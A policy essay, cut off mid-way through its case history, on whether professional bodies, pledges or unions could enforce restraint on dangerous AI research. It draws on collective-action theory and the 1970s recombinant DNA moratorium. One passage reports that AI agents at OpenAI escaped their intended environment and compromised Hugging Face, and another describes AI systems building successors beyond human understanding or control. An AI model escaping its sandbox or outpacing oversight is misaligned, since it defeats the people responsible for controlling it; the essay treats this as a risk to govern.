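# Can Professional Bodies Enforce Norms on Dangerous AI Work?

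## Professional bodies, norms and the means of enforcing them

A professional body is an organisation through which the practitioners of one occupation set standards for their own conduct. Medicine and law have powerful ones. Scientists have also occasionally agreed among themselves to refrain from dangerous work, as molecular biologists did in the 1970s when they paused some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms). It is an open question whether machine learning researchers, who build AI systems that learn from data, could agree on such a restraint and enforce it. The question became pressing in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for pacing (deliberately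 slowing) automated AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". The signers, who included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, turned to a government rather than to any institution of their own profession.

A norm is a shared rule, written or unwritten, about what practitioners should or should not do. Enforcement means detecting breaches and imposing sanctions severe enough that most people comply. Sanctions can include the loss of a licence, funding, a publication, a job or a good reputation. Computing has many norms but little enforcement. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, noted that at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and cited a meta-analysis which found that simply having a code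 of conduct had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

### Five forms of collective power

Practitioners can act together through a learned society, a licensing board, a conference or repository, a trade union, or a jointly signed letter. Unions and groups of signatories are not strictly professional bodies, since unions exist to bargain with employers and signatories have no organisation behind them. They are included here because they too can impose consequences for breaking norms.

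The learned societies that matter most for AI are the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They publish journals, run conferences and keep codes of ethics, but nobody has to join them to work in AI. Under the code that AAAI adopted in January 2019, adapted from the ACM's, AI professionals should avoid harm and report any sign of a risk that might cause it, and may need to blow the whistle if leaders do nothing. A member who breaks the code risks suspension or expulsion.

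A licensing board has legal authority to decide who may practise, and a person who carries on after losing a licence breaks the law. Conferences and repositories have no such authority, but they control which work the field sees and credits. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at a few large conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, and post papers on arXiv, a repository that does not require peer review. About 26,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI.

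Trade unions can organise a joint refusal to work and make demands about more than pay. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, gave the example of American employees who had pressed their companies to take public stands on LGBT rights. Few staff at technology companies belong to a union, though more do in universities. They have used open letters instead. An ad hoc group of signatories needs no charter, dues or officers, but without them it has no means of enforcing norms on its members. Nobody can expel a signer of *Pacing the Frontier*, and signers could return to the same research without breaking a promise, because they requested government action and did not commit to stopping anything themselves.

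### What enforcement takes

Enforcement requires an agreed rule that is precise enough for someone to break, and "avoid harm" is too vague. The AAAI code requires people who intentionally build harm into a system to ensure that the harm is "ethically justified", but a weapons engineer and a pacifist could both claim to meet that standard. Mittelstadt similarly argued that reasonable people interpret words like fairness and dignity in conflicting ways, and that the conflict appears only when someone tries to apply them.

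Someone then has to notice a breach, and someone has to impose a sanction. ACM's written procedure, as of 2022, shows how much work this involves. A complaint should normally arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of the ethics committee decides whether it falls within the policy, and may drop it. If it goes forward, staff or committee members interview people and collect documents, and the chair recommends a remedy, from a letter of admonishment to a ban on publishing in ACM venues or expulsion. A member who disputes the finding can get a hearing before the society's council, which decides whether the violation more likely than not took place. Three-fourths of all council members must agree before any sanction takes effect. The chair and chief executive may also decline complaints in which another organisation has "a more substantial interest", which could cover most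 of what an engineer does for an employer.

ACM seldom uses its careful procedure, even though it serves computing professionals worldwide. Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, reported five to ten complaints a year under the code of ethics, of which two to five were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate. Complaints about ACM's own publications, such as allegations of plagiarism, numbered about a hundred a year, of which some 35 were actionable. The low number of ethics complaints does not prove that members behave well, because a society that waits for complaints will rarely hear about work done inside companies.

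The hardest requirement is to keep imposing sanctions when people gain from breaking the rule. *The social dilemma in AI development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) describes the problem from the developer's side. Society wants ethical development, the company wants profit and survival, and the developer wants first to keep a job and then to live in a decent society. A developer who objects may meet indifference or a threat of replacement. Companies face the same problem, because a company that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals. Objectors fail because of substitution, which means that other people, organisations or machines take over the task they refused. Strümke and colleagues propose to prevent this with a mandatory licence for developers of riskier systems. Later writers, including Sharma (2025), want to turn AI engineering into a profession.

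### Who holds the levers

There are six ways to give disapproval practical consequences. Each is available either to practitioners at large or to a gatekeeper, meaning a person or institution whose consent practitioners need to work, publish or be paid.

| Lever | What the holder can withhold | Who holds it in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Permission to practise | Almost nobody; a few jurisdictions regulate software engineers |
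| Membership | Standing in a society | ACM, IEEE, AAAI |
| Funding | Salaries, grants, computing power | Frontier developers, investors and chip suppliers; for universities, mainly governments and foundations |
| Publication | A place to present results | Conferences, journals, repositories |
| Labour | The work itself | Research and engineering staff |
| Reputation | The good opinion of peers and employers | Colleagues across the field, and the press |

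Licensing barely exists for software engineers. Canadian provinces restrict the title of software engineer but vary in how far they control the work itself. In the United States, NCEES, the council that sets engineering licence exams, introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 and dropped it after the April 2019 sitting. The exam drew only 81 candidates in five sittings, presumably because software engineers could find work without it.

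Membership gives a professional body some power to enforce norms, but little if people can practise without a licence. As Mittelstadt observed, ACM and IEEE can expel members, but those members can go on practising. IEEE's *Notice to Membership* (2023), for example, announced that the board had suspended a senior member for five years for violating its code of ethics. The person still had a university affiliation on the date of the notice. Researchers would apparently welcome a larger role for such societies. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and asked how far they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest. Non-governmental scientific associations were among the most trusted, scoring above 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, although they had little part in managing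 the technology. Only 17% of those contacted replied, and researchers who trust a society may not follow its rules.

No professional body controls the funding for frontier AI research. This research also depends on enormous computing power, and companies control access to it. Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

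Pressure from AI staff looked like the strongest way to enforce norms in 2020, when Belfield argued that their scarce skills gave them unusual bargaining power. Estimates of the talent pool then ranged too widely to be very useful, from about 22,000 people to 300,000, but salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for specialists with little industry experience suggested that demand exceeded supply. Non-disclosure agreements and the lack of unions weakened the staff's position. The scarcity may also be temporary, since leading companies now believe they could be close to automating AI research, which would let them replace staff who refuse to do the work.

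Individuals can easily use reputation to enforce norms, but organisations have to be more careful. When ACM considered telling more people about members it had found guilty of misconduct, its lawyers warned of a "significant" risk of a defamation claim, Communications of the ACM reported.

### What counts as dangerous AI work

Dangerous AI work is work that could lead to large-scale killing or to people losing control of AI systems. Strümke and colleagues open with the example of a hiring tool that discriminates against minorities, which is unethical but not dangerous in this sense.

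Autonomous weapons, which can select and kill targets without a person making the decision, are the clearest case. Somebody orders and pays for them, so there is a contract for employees or journalists to discover.

Rules are harder to write for models that help make pathogens, because a developer can build one without intending to. The ability can come with general competence in biology, and the same model may help both a student and a poisoner. A norm would have to govern the training data, the tests a developer runs, or whether the developer releases the model.

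*Pacing the Frontier* was prompted mainly by concern about AI systems that build their successors without human direction. If such systems sharply speed up research, their abilities could exceed anyone's ability to understand or control them. The research itself is the dangerous step, and a company can do it without releasing anything. Small losses of control have already happened. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

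### The organisation of machine learning research

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, contrasted AI with medicine for Stanford HAI. A person who invents a drug in a garage cannot try it on the neighbours without the regulator's approval, but a person with an AI model can train, deploy and share it at will. This is no longer quite true of frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another after officials judged its capabilities. However, these controls apply to models, not to who may work as a machine learning researcher, and there is no settled definition of who counts as one. Mittelstadt pointed out that AI developers come from many disciplines with different histories and obligations, so they lack the shared training that gives doctors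 a common ethic.

Frontier AI work is concentrated in a few companies. Of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, industry alone produced 87 and academia alone produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42 between them. The count uses a hand-picked list rather than a census, but the imbalance is too large to be explained by how the models were selected. The pattern is nearly reversed for research papers. Where the sector was known, academia wrote 68% of AI publications in 2024 and industry 11%. A conference can therefore reach most of the people who publish but still have little influence over the companies that train the largest models. Those companies also disclose less than they used to. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, and several leading companies no longer report how large their models are or how long training took,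 so outsiders would struggle to detect a breach of any rule about training.

The rest of the field is spread widely. The United States produced 50 of the notable models of 2025, China 30 and South Korea, in third place, five. Many developers publish open weights, the numbers a model has learned in training, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Model uploads to Hugging Face more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. A norm among frontier developers would need the agreement of perhaps a dozen employers, most of them in two rival countries. Extending it to open-weight work would mean binding people who have no employer, professional society or government in common, and nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them.

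### A yardstick for the cases

People remember many episodes of scientific restraint as successes or failures without saying what they succeeded or failed at. Success can mean that people complied, that the restraint lasted, or that it changed the outcome.

Compliance concerns only whether practitioners kept to the norm. It is most informative when they had something to gain by breaking it, because a promise to avoid work that nobody wanted to do is easy to keep. Duration has to be judged against what the group intended. A moratorium is an agreed temporary stop to a defined class of work, so it has not failed if it ends on schedule with safety rules in place, but it has failed if it collapses when the first commercial application appears.

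The outcome is the hardest to judge, since it depends on what would have happened without the restraint. Even perfect compliance can leave the outcome unchanged, as when every engineer at one company refuses a weapons contract and a rival delivers the same weapon on time. Partial compliance can achieve more. If half the laboratories in a field hold off for two years while a regulator writes its rules, the delay may be worth having even though the other half never stopped.

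## Theory: when a group can hold its members to a restraint

A researcher who gives up dangerous work makes the sacrifice alone, while everyone benefits from the added safety, including colleagues who carried on. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that because of this kind of mismatch, rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act for their common interest, even when they all agree on what it is, unless someone coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward for taking part. Small groups can do better, though they usually still do less than would be best for them.

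### The threshold game

Suppose that 1,000 researchers do the same kind of work. Stopping costs each person who stops 2 units of whatever they value, and all 1,000 gain 5 if at least 600 stop. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, analysed games of this type, in which a shared benefit arrives only once enough people contribute. Each researcher faces four possible results:

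| | Fewer than 600 stop | At least 600 stop |
|---|---|---|
| This researcher stops | −2 | 3 |
| This researcher carries on | 0 | 5 |

An outcome is stable if nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. The outcome where nobody stops is stable, because a researcher who stopped alone would go from 0 to −2. The outcome where exactly 600 stop is also stable. Each of the 600 has 3 and would drop to 0 by going back to work, since the count would fall to 599 and the benefit would vanish. Each of the other 400 has 5 and would drop to 3 by stopping. An outcome where 601 stop is unstable, because any one of them could go from 3 to 5 by resuming work.

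The group gains 3,800 in total if 600 stop and nothing if nobody does, but either situation can persist, depending on what the researchers expect of each other. In a large group, one researcher's choice is unlikely to decide the result, because it does so only if exactly 599 others stop. Even in the most favourable case, where each of the other 999 stops with a probability of about 60%, the chance of that is about 2.6%. A researcher who stops then gives up 2 for an expected benefit of 0.13. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, proved a general version for groups whose members lose different amounts by acting, with each amount known only to that member. If success requires a fixed share of the group to act, nobody acts once an unorganised group is large enough.

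A little organisation helps a great deal. In Battaglini and Palfrey's solution, an organiser asks who would be willing to act and calls on nobody if too few volunteer. If 750 volunteer and the task needs 600, the organiser picks 600 at random, and each of them knows that the effort will fail if they back out. The organiser needs no power to punish anyone. This can work for groups of several thousand, but in a society of tens of millions it does no better than having no organiser, and only coercion works. It also fails with anyone who would lose more by acting than they would gain from the group's success. A researcher who would lose 6 by stopping will refuse even when the result depends on that one decision.

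### What professional bodies can withhold

Olson thought that professional associations owed their strength to the services they sold, and that their political power was a by-product. The American Medical Association of the mid-twentieth century helped its members fight malpractice suits, published the journals they read and ran conferences that kept them up to date. In a Michigan survey, 89% of doctors received the association's journal. One doctor who founded a cooperative hospital lost his membership of the local medical society, and with it his malpractice insurance and the chance to have other doctors testify for him. The American Association of University Professors never had comparable power, mainly, he thought, because separate learned societies ran the journals and conferences that professors needed.

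If Olson was right, a professional body can enforce a restraint only if it controls something that members want for other reasons. But a body with that control may use it for its own ends. In 1945, the same medical association blocked a city council's programme for a public hospital in Denver.

Companies organise more easily because there are fewer of them. Olson cited 421 American trade associations in metal products, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. By this reasoning, a handful of frontier developers should be able to agree on a restraint more easily than their thousands of employees.

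*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines whether two profit-seeking developers would slow down without a government to make them. Each firm continuously chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (an all-out race), while a safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or in the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate below racing speed. The firms may race without restraint. Alternatively, two firms that are level with each other may both pause while they are not too far above the threshold, and race once they are beyond that point. An agreement that would have held early on may therefore be impossible later, presumably in part because safety would require a longer pause. If the threshold rises at a quarter of racing speed, one year of racing puts the firms far enough ahead that safety research needs three years to catch up.

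### Deterrence, and communities that police themselves

A norm deters a breach when the probability of detection multiplied by the sanction exceeds the gain. Suppose a researcher would earn an extra $200,000 by joining a forbidden project. A $1 million sanction would deter the researcher if the chance of detection is above 20%. If only one breach in twenty is detected, the sanction has to exceed $4 million. Expulsion from a learned society might cost a member $10,000 in lost standing, which would not deter the breach even if detection were certain.

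Someone also has to be willing to punish members who break the rule. In the threshold game, the 600 who stopped could threaten to go back to work unless the other 400 joined them, but if they carried out the threat, each of the 600 would lose the 3 units they had gained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* makes the general point that contributors who punish free riders by withdrawing also harm themselves. A usable sanction has to fall on the person who broke the rule and leave the shared benefit intact.

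The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that many communities can hold their members to a restraint by themselves. She and her colleagues collected cases of fishers, farmers and forest users who had kept one another from exhausting a shared resource, often for generations. She found no particular rule that separated the lasting arrangements from the failures, so she looked for broader regularities, which she called design principles. She reported that about two-thirds of more than 100 later studies supported them.

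Four of the principles apply readily to professions. A community needs clear boundaries so that everyone knows who may use the resource, and a profession likewise has to settle who counts as a practitioner and which work the rule covers. Monitors should be users themselves or answer to them. Sanctions should start very low and grow with repeated breaches, as when a professional society moves from a private warning to expulsion. The state should recognise the group's right to make its own rules. For a profession, this recognition could range from a statute that creates a licensing board to an assurance that members may lawfully agree to refuse work.

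The evidence is strongest for monitoring. Among 178 groups of forest users, those that monitored more had denser forests, whether or not they were formally organised. This is only a correlation, and people who care about a forest may both watch it more closely and cut less of it. According to *Popular information*, the Nobel organisation's summary of Ostrom's work, insiders monitor and enforce better than outsiders.

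Experiments support the idea that members should help make the rules. Ostrom's team gave groups of eight people a shared resource that paid best if they held back. Groups that could fine each other but could not talk spent so much on fines that they lost most of the benefit. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines earned 90% of the maximum. In Colombia, other researchers ran a similar game with villagers who lived off local forests. In five villages, the players could talk between rounds. In another five, the experimenters announced a limit on harvesting, with a penalty and a 1 in 16 chance of inspection, and these villagers took more than those who had talked. Weak enforcement from outside may therefore be worse than none, because people who would have held back voluntarily start to calculate whether anyone will catch them.

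Olson allowed that coercion or "some other special device" could make a large group act. Ostrom's work corrects his theory without overturning it, by showing that members can build such devices without waiting for a government. But the communities she studied had early warning of harm, since fishers who take too much soon see smaller catches. A profession guarding against a rare catastrophe would lack that advantage, because researchers who break a safety norm may see nothing wrong for years.

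### The unilateralist's curse

People also break ranks because they sincerely believe a restraint is mistaken. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) why at least one group is more likely to do this as more groups become able to act. If each of *n* groups independently breaks ranks with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 0.02, the chance is about 10% for 5 groups and 64% for 50. To bring the risk for 50 groups down to 10%, *p* would have to fall to about a tenth of that value, or 0.002.

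Each agent in Bostrom and colleagues' own model wants to go ahead only if the result would be good for everyone, but judges this with some random error. If an action is harmful by an amount equal to one standard deviation of that error, a single agent has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a benefit. With four such agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, because the most optimistic agent decides for all. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known its mechanism, and all four kept it secret. Then staff at the American magazine the *Progressive*, who believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, worked it out and published it.

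The proposed remedy is for agents in this position to defer to the group, for example by holding a majority vote and abiding by it. If five agents each have a 16% chance of error, the chance that at least one mistakenly goes ahead is 58% when each acts alone, while the chance of a mistaken majority is about 3%. Deciding who should vote is awkward. If only those able to do the work can vote, this excludes people who never acquired the ability because they thought the work was wrong. There is also a case for excluding anyone who intends to go ahead whatever the result.

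The main objection, which Bostrom and colleagues raised themselves, is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have outvoted. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among those with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the argument, builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answered the objection by suggesting that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that scholars in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection seems strongest for disclosures like Ellsberg's. It is much weaker for an experiment that nobody can undo, because one mistake could be catastrophic even if mavericks have a good average record.

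The 64% figure also assumes that the groups decide independently. Groups that share evidence or fear the same regulator tend to keep or break the restraint together, which lowers the chance that a lone group defects. But one breach makes the next more likely, because the groups still holding back then fall behind without preventing anything.

### Substitution

An employer can weaken a refusal by replacing the lost work. If 10% of a workforce refuses a task and the employer replaces 80% of what they would have produced, output falls by only 2%. In general, the fall equals the share of work refused multiplied by the share of that work the employer doesn't replace.

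In the threshold game, substitution can make the benefit unattainable even if every researcher stops work. Suppose everyone gains only if output falls by at least 12%. When the employer can replace 80% of the lost work, 600 of the 1,000 researchers have to stop, as in the original example. When it can replace 90%, output falls by only 10% even if all 1,000 stop, which is too little to produce the benefit.

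This arithmetic assumes that all researchers are equally productive and that replacements start immediately. If the 10% who refuse had been doing 30% of the work, the loss would be 6%. Replacements also take time to hire and train, so a stoppage might cause a sharp delay even if it barely changed output over several years. Automation would shorten that delay.

### The conditional pledge

A conditional pledge to stop work binds its signers only once a stated number of others have made it. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, proposed such a pledge for frontier researchers. Signers would stop work on AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of each frontier developer signed too. They could take leave, walk out, or turn up and work only on safety. The post left *K* and *N* open and proposed a survey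 to find out what staff would accept. The idea came partly from biologists' voluntary halt to research on mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules).

Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the website would keep the names confidential until enough people had signed. In the meantime, it would publish a running tally for each company under a label such as "Org A". The public could see from the tallies how many researchers were prepared to make a personal sacrifice, and signers could see when the stoppage was near. The author thought even a pledge that never took effect would have some value as evidence against leaving the industry to regulate itself.

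*Gaining Assurances* (Lee, 2012) describes a family of similar arrangements, including offers on the discount website Groupon, that promise people their money back depending on what others do. They work by removing a risk, without punishing anyone. In the threshold game, a conditional pledge changes the −2 in the table to 0, because a researcher who signs when too few others do keeps working and loses nothing.

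The payoff of 5 in the table still applies. Once 600 others have signed, a further researcher gets 3 by signing and 5 by not signing. Researchers do better by signing only if their chance of being the decisive 600th signer is more than two-thirds of the chance that the pledge will succeed without them. The more confident they are that the pledge will succeed, the less reason they have to sign it, and once a public tally has passed *N*, latecomers can see that their signatures aren't needed.

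Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, tested this problem in the laboratory. They promised some players their contribution back if the group effort failed, and told others that everyone would have to contribute if it succeeded. In three replications, the money-back guarantee did no better than an ordinary dilemma, while the enforced fair share significantly raised contributions. Players' expectations of each other gave some support to the idea that confidence in success undermines the guarantee, but this did not fully explain the result. The findings are less encouraging about refunds than the theory of Palfrey and Rosenthal, who had found that refunds allow outcomes with more contributors when people choose partly at random.

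Enforcing a fair share would fix the pledge in theory. If all 1,000 researchers had to stop once 600 had signed, those who held out would get 3 like everyone else, and signing could never leave anyone worse off. Under the proposal, nobody has the power to compel this, but reputation might help. If carrying on while colleagues had stopped lowered a researcher's payoff by more than 2, through guilt or lost respect, joining would be the better choice. The sharp cutoff also exaggerates the temptation to hold out, because in reality a 601st person who stopped would probably slow the work a little further.

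Requiring *N* signers at every company creates another weakness. The author's provisional list has seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had an independent 80% chance of reaching *N*, the chance that all seven would reach it is only 21%. Bostrom and colleagues treat cases like this, where any one member can spoil a joint effort, as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. Dropping the slower companies would make the pledge easier to trigger but would encourage substitution. One commenter estimated that companies such as Meta and xAI were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year's pause would need their staff as well. The author replied that companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that there might not be much time left for a walkout to have a major effect.

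Signers would also need to know whether the others had stopped. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a company may find it easier to pause alone, on its own terms, than to promise a pause that depends on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. Outsiders can count signatures, but it is much harder for them to establish whether a signer who still comes to the office is working only on safety.

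The author expected fear of dismissal and of damage to careers and reputations to put many people off, and some could not afford months without pay. About two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, and those on H-1B work visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. For them, the loss from stopping may well exceed the 5 units in the game, and then no assurance about what colleagues will do is enough. Verifying employment is also a problem, because the author knew of no way to authenticate a work email address without risking the employer finding out. Staff at Chinese laboratories might face government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing their jobs, in a country with fewer precedents for this kind of collective action. The author asked readers whether a pledge that did not rely on Chinese staff would still be worth making.

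## Case history: the recombinant DNA moratorium

In July 1974, eleven biologists in the United States asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They set no minimum number of participants and had no way to penalise anyone who carried on. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. Two years later the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that paid for most American biomedical research, issued safety guidelines for this work and could withhold money from institutions that ignored them. There were two known breaches of the guidelines, one deliberate.

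### The technique and the feared hazard

Biologists need many copies of a gene to study it. By the early 1970s, they had enzymes that cut DNA at precise points and others that joined the pieces, even pieces from different species. Many bacteria also carry a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that copies itself separately from the cell's other DNA. If a researcher splices a foreign gene into a plasmid and puts the plasmid into a bacterium, the bacterium's descendants all carry the gene. A single cell of *E. coli*, the usual laboratory bacterium, can multiply into 100 billion in a day, according to the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025). Some of these bacteria can also make the protein that the gene codes for, which is how companies later produced human insulin.

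*E. coli* also lives in the human gut and can pass DNA to other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A researcher who gave it a gene for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, or a gene from a tumour virus, might create a germ that infected laboratory staff and then spread. SV40, a monkey virus that produces tumours in hamsters, caused particular concern. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalled that it had already contaminated some lots of polio vaccine and that many recipients had antibodies to it. Fredrickson, who was director of the NIH when it issued the guidelines, also described how carelessly many molecular biologists handled microbes. They worked with viruses on open benches and drew cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier.

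### From a telephone call to a moratorium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was joining DNA from SV40 to bacterial DNA, and his graduate student Janet Mertz hoped to put the result into *E. coli*. Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. On 28 June 1971, one of her instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed and argued back, but then consulted colleagues, most of whom also disliked the plan. He halted the experiment in December. He later said that he was willing to take the risk himself but doubted that he could make that choice for the people who worked around him.

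Pollack had no stake in the technique and thought this was why he had spoken up. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), which draws on interviews with Berg and two other biologists, quotes Pollack admitting that he would probably have found a reason not to worry if he had been using the technique himself. Berg noticed the same habit in others, who readily saw the danger in their colleagues' experiments but not in their own.

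At first the necessary enzymes and skills were so rare that hardly anyone outside Stanford could have made recombinant DNA. Mertz then cut the number of enzymes from six to two, and Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) developed a simpler method that could combine DNA from any two organisms. Researchers who heard about this method at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in June 1973 voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. A smaller majority voted to publish the request. The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, warned in their letter that such molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public", according to *The DNA Dilemma* in Invention & Technology. *Science* published the letter that September.

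The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. Its members' letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, distinguished three classes of experiment:

| Class | Experiment | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Building plasmids that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to form toxins | Defer |
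| Type 2 | Joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid | Defer |
| Animal genes | Joining fragments of animal DNA to DNA from a plasmid or a bacterial virus | Weigh carefully |

The deferral was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to stop such molecules from spreading. Berg and colleagues also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting in early 1975. They acknowledged that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated".

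The committee made its request about animal genes milder, giving up some coverage in the hope of better compliance. David Baltimore, a member, later explained that the case against those experiments was vaguer and more convoluted, and that a stronger request would have made the whole letter harder to accept.

Grace reports that scientists universally observed the moratorium, despite widespread complaints about it. Her evidence is mainly the recollection of Berg and Singer, who had helped bring the moratorium about. Cook-Deegan also knew of no violations when he wrote *Do Research Moratoria Work?* for a US federal bioethics commission. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a discreet breach might have escaped notice. But rivals in a small and competitive field had good reason to expose a cheat, and the later breaches of the guidelines did come out. The record of compliance is probably accurate,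 or close to it.

### The Asilomar conference

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to lift the moratorium. About 60 came from outside the United States. Sixteen were journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Alex Capron, who attended, told Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the participants mostly talked about how exciting the work would be. During breaks they queued at a payphone to tell colleagues at home about the latest advances.

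Berg thought this enthusiasm saved the meeting. The organisers had mixed scientific talks with discussion of risks because they expected a conference about risk alone to bore people. Sydney Brenner, a British-based biologist and one of the organisers, then proposed using bacteria too weakened to live outside a laboratory. Participants who disagreed about how great the danger was could still work together to reduce it.

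On the last evening, lawyers described what might happen if an experiment hurt someone. Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had asked Berg for an invitation, explained that researchers and their institutions could be liable. He added that Labor Department inspectors might arrive unannounced and could fine them. Dworkin thought these points were elementary, but they shocked his audience. According to Berg, some scientists who had been inclined to resume work now agreed that they could not leave without making recommendations.

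The organisers had planned to avoid a vote the next morning because they expected to lose it, but Brenner asked for one. According to an observer, no more than five or six people voted against any part of the draft. The participants recommended that research resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, and that scientists continue to defer a few of the most dangerous experiments. The moratorium had lasted seven months and ended much as the scientists who proposed it had intended, with safety rules ready to replace it.

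### The NIH guidelines

The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) adopted the Asilomar draft as interim rules almost immediately after the conference. Permanent guidelines took another 16 months. In July 1975 the committee overrode a draft by its subcommittee, and 48 biologists signed a petition complaining that the new version substantially lowered safety standards. The committee revised its proposals again, and the NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

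The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes two kinds of requirement that each permitted experiment had to meet. Requirements for the laboratory ranged from P1, which meant standard good practice, to P4, which meant airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Requirements for the organism ranged from EK1 to EK3. EK1 was the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, EK2 was a weakened strain of which only one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 was a weakened strain that researchers had also tested for safety by feeding it to animals.

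The guidelines were legally weaker than a regulation and were enforced through contracts. An institution that took NIH money had to follow them or risk losing its funding. It had to apply them to all its recombinant DNA research, so a professor could not avoid them by using money from another source. Baltimore told Grace that the NIH then supplied more than 90% of the money for research. Two large private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, also required their grant holders to comply.

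This arrangement also let the NIH relax the rules without an act of Congress as evidence of safety accumulated, and scientists had less reason to defy restrictions they expected to disappear. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and some were part of the high school curriculum.

### Two breaches and a false alarm

The first known breach took place at UCSF in early 1977, during a race to clone the gene for insulin. Researchers there wanted to use a new plasmid, pBR322, which the RAC provisionally approved in January, but the rules also required the NIH director to certify it. Boyer phoned his laboratory with news of the approval, and a colleague told Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich took approval to mean permission and began work. Cook-Deegan reports that Ullrich learned of the mistake at a laboratory meeting on 4 February,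 yet went on to confirm on 2 March that he had cloned the rat insulin gene. Peter Seeburg, also at UCSF, had used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

Ullrich destroyed his bacteria on 19 March, after the head of his laboratory had discussed the matter with the NIH's deputy director. He then repeated the work with a plasmid that the NIH certified in April. The laboratory's leaders announced the result at a press conference in May without mentioning the breach. Other scientists wondered how the group had worked so fast under the rules. A Harvard group was taking much longer over similar experiments, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977). *Science* first reported the breach on 30 September.

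The breach led to Senate hearings and to investigations by the university and the NIH, which ended without further action. By then the NIH had certified pBR322, which turned out to be safer than the plasmid Ullrich had used as a substitute. The silence about the breach is more troubling, because Congress was considering laws to control the research that spring, and Cook-Deegan thought that news of the breach might have led to stricter, less flexible legislation. The breach came up again in a patent dispute with the drug company Eli Lilly, in which a federal judge questioned the findings of the 1977 investigations, and the university appealed.

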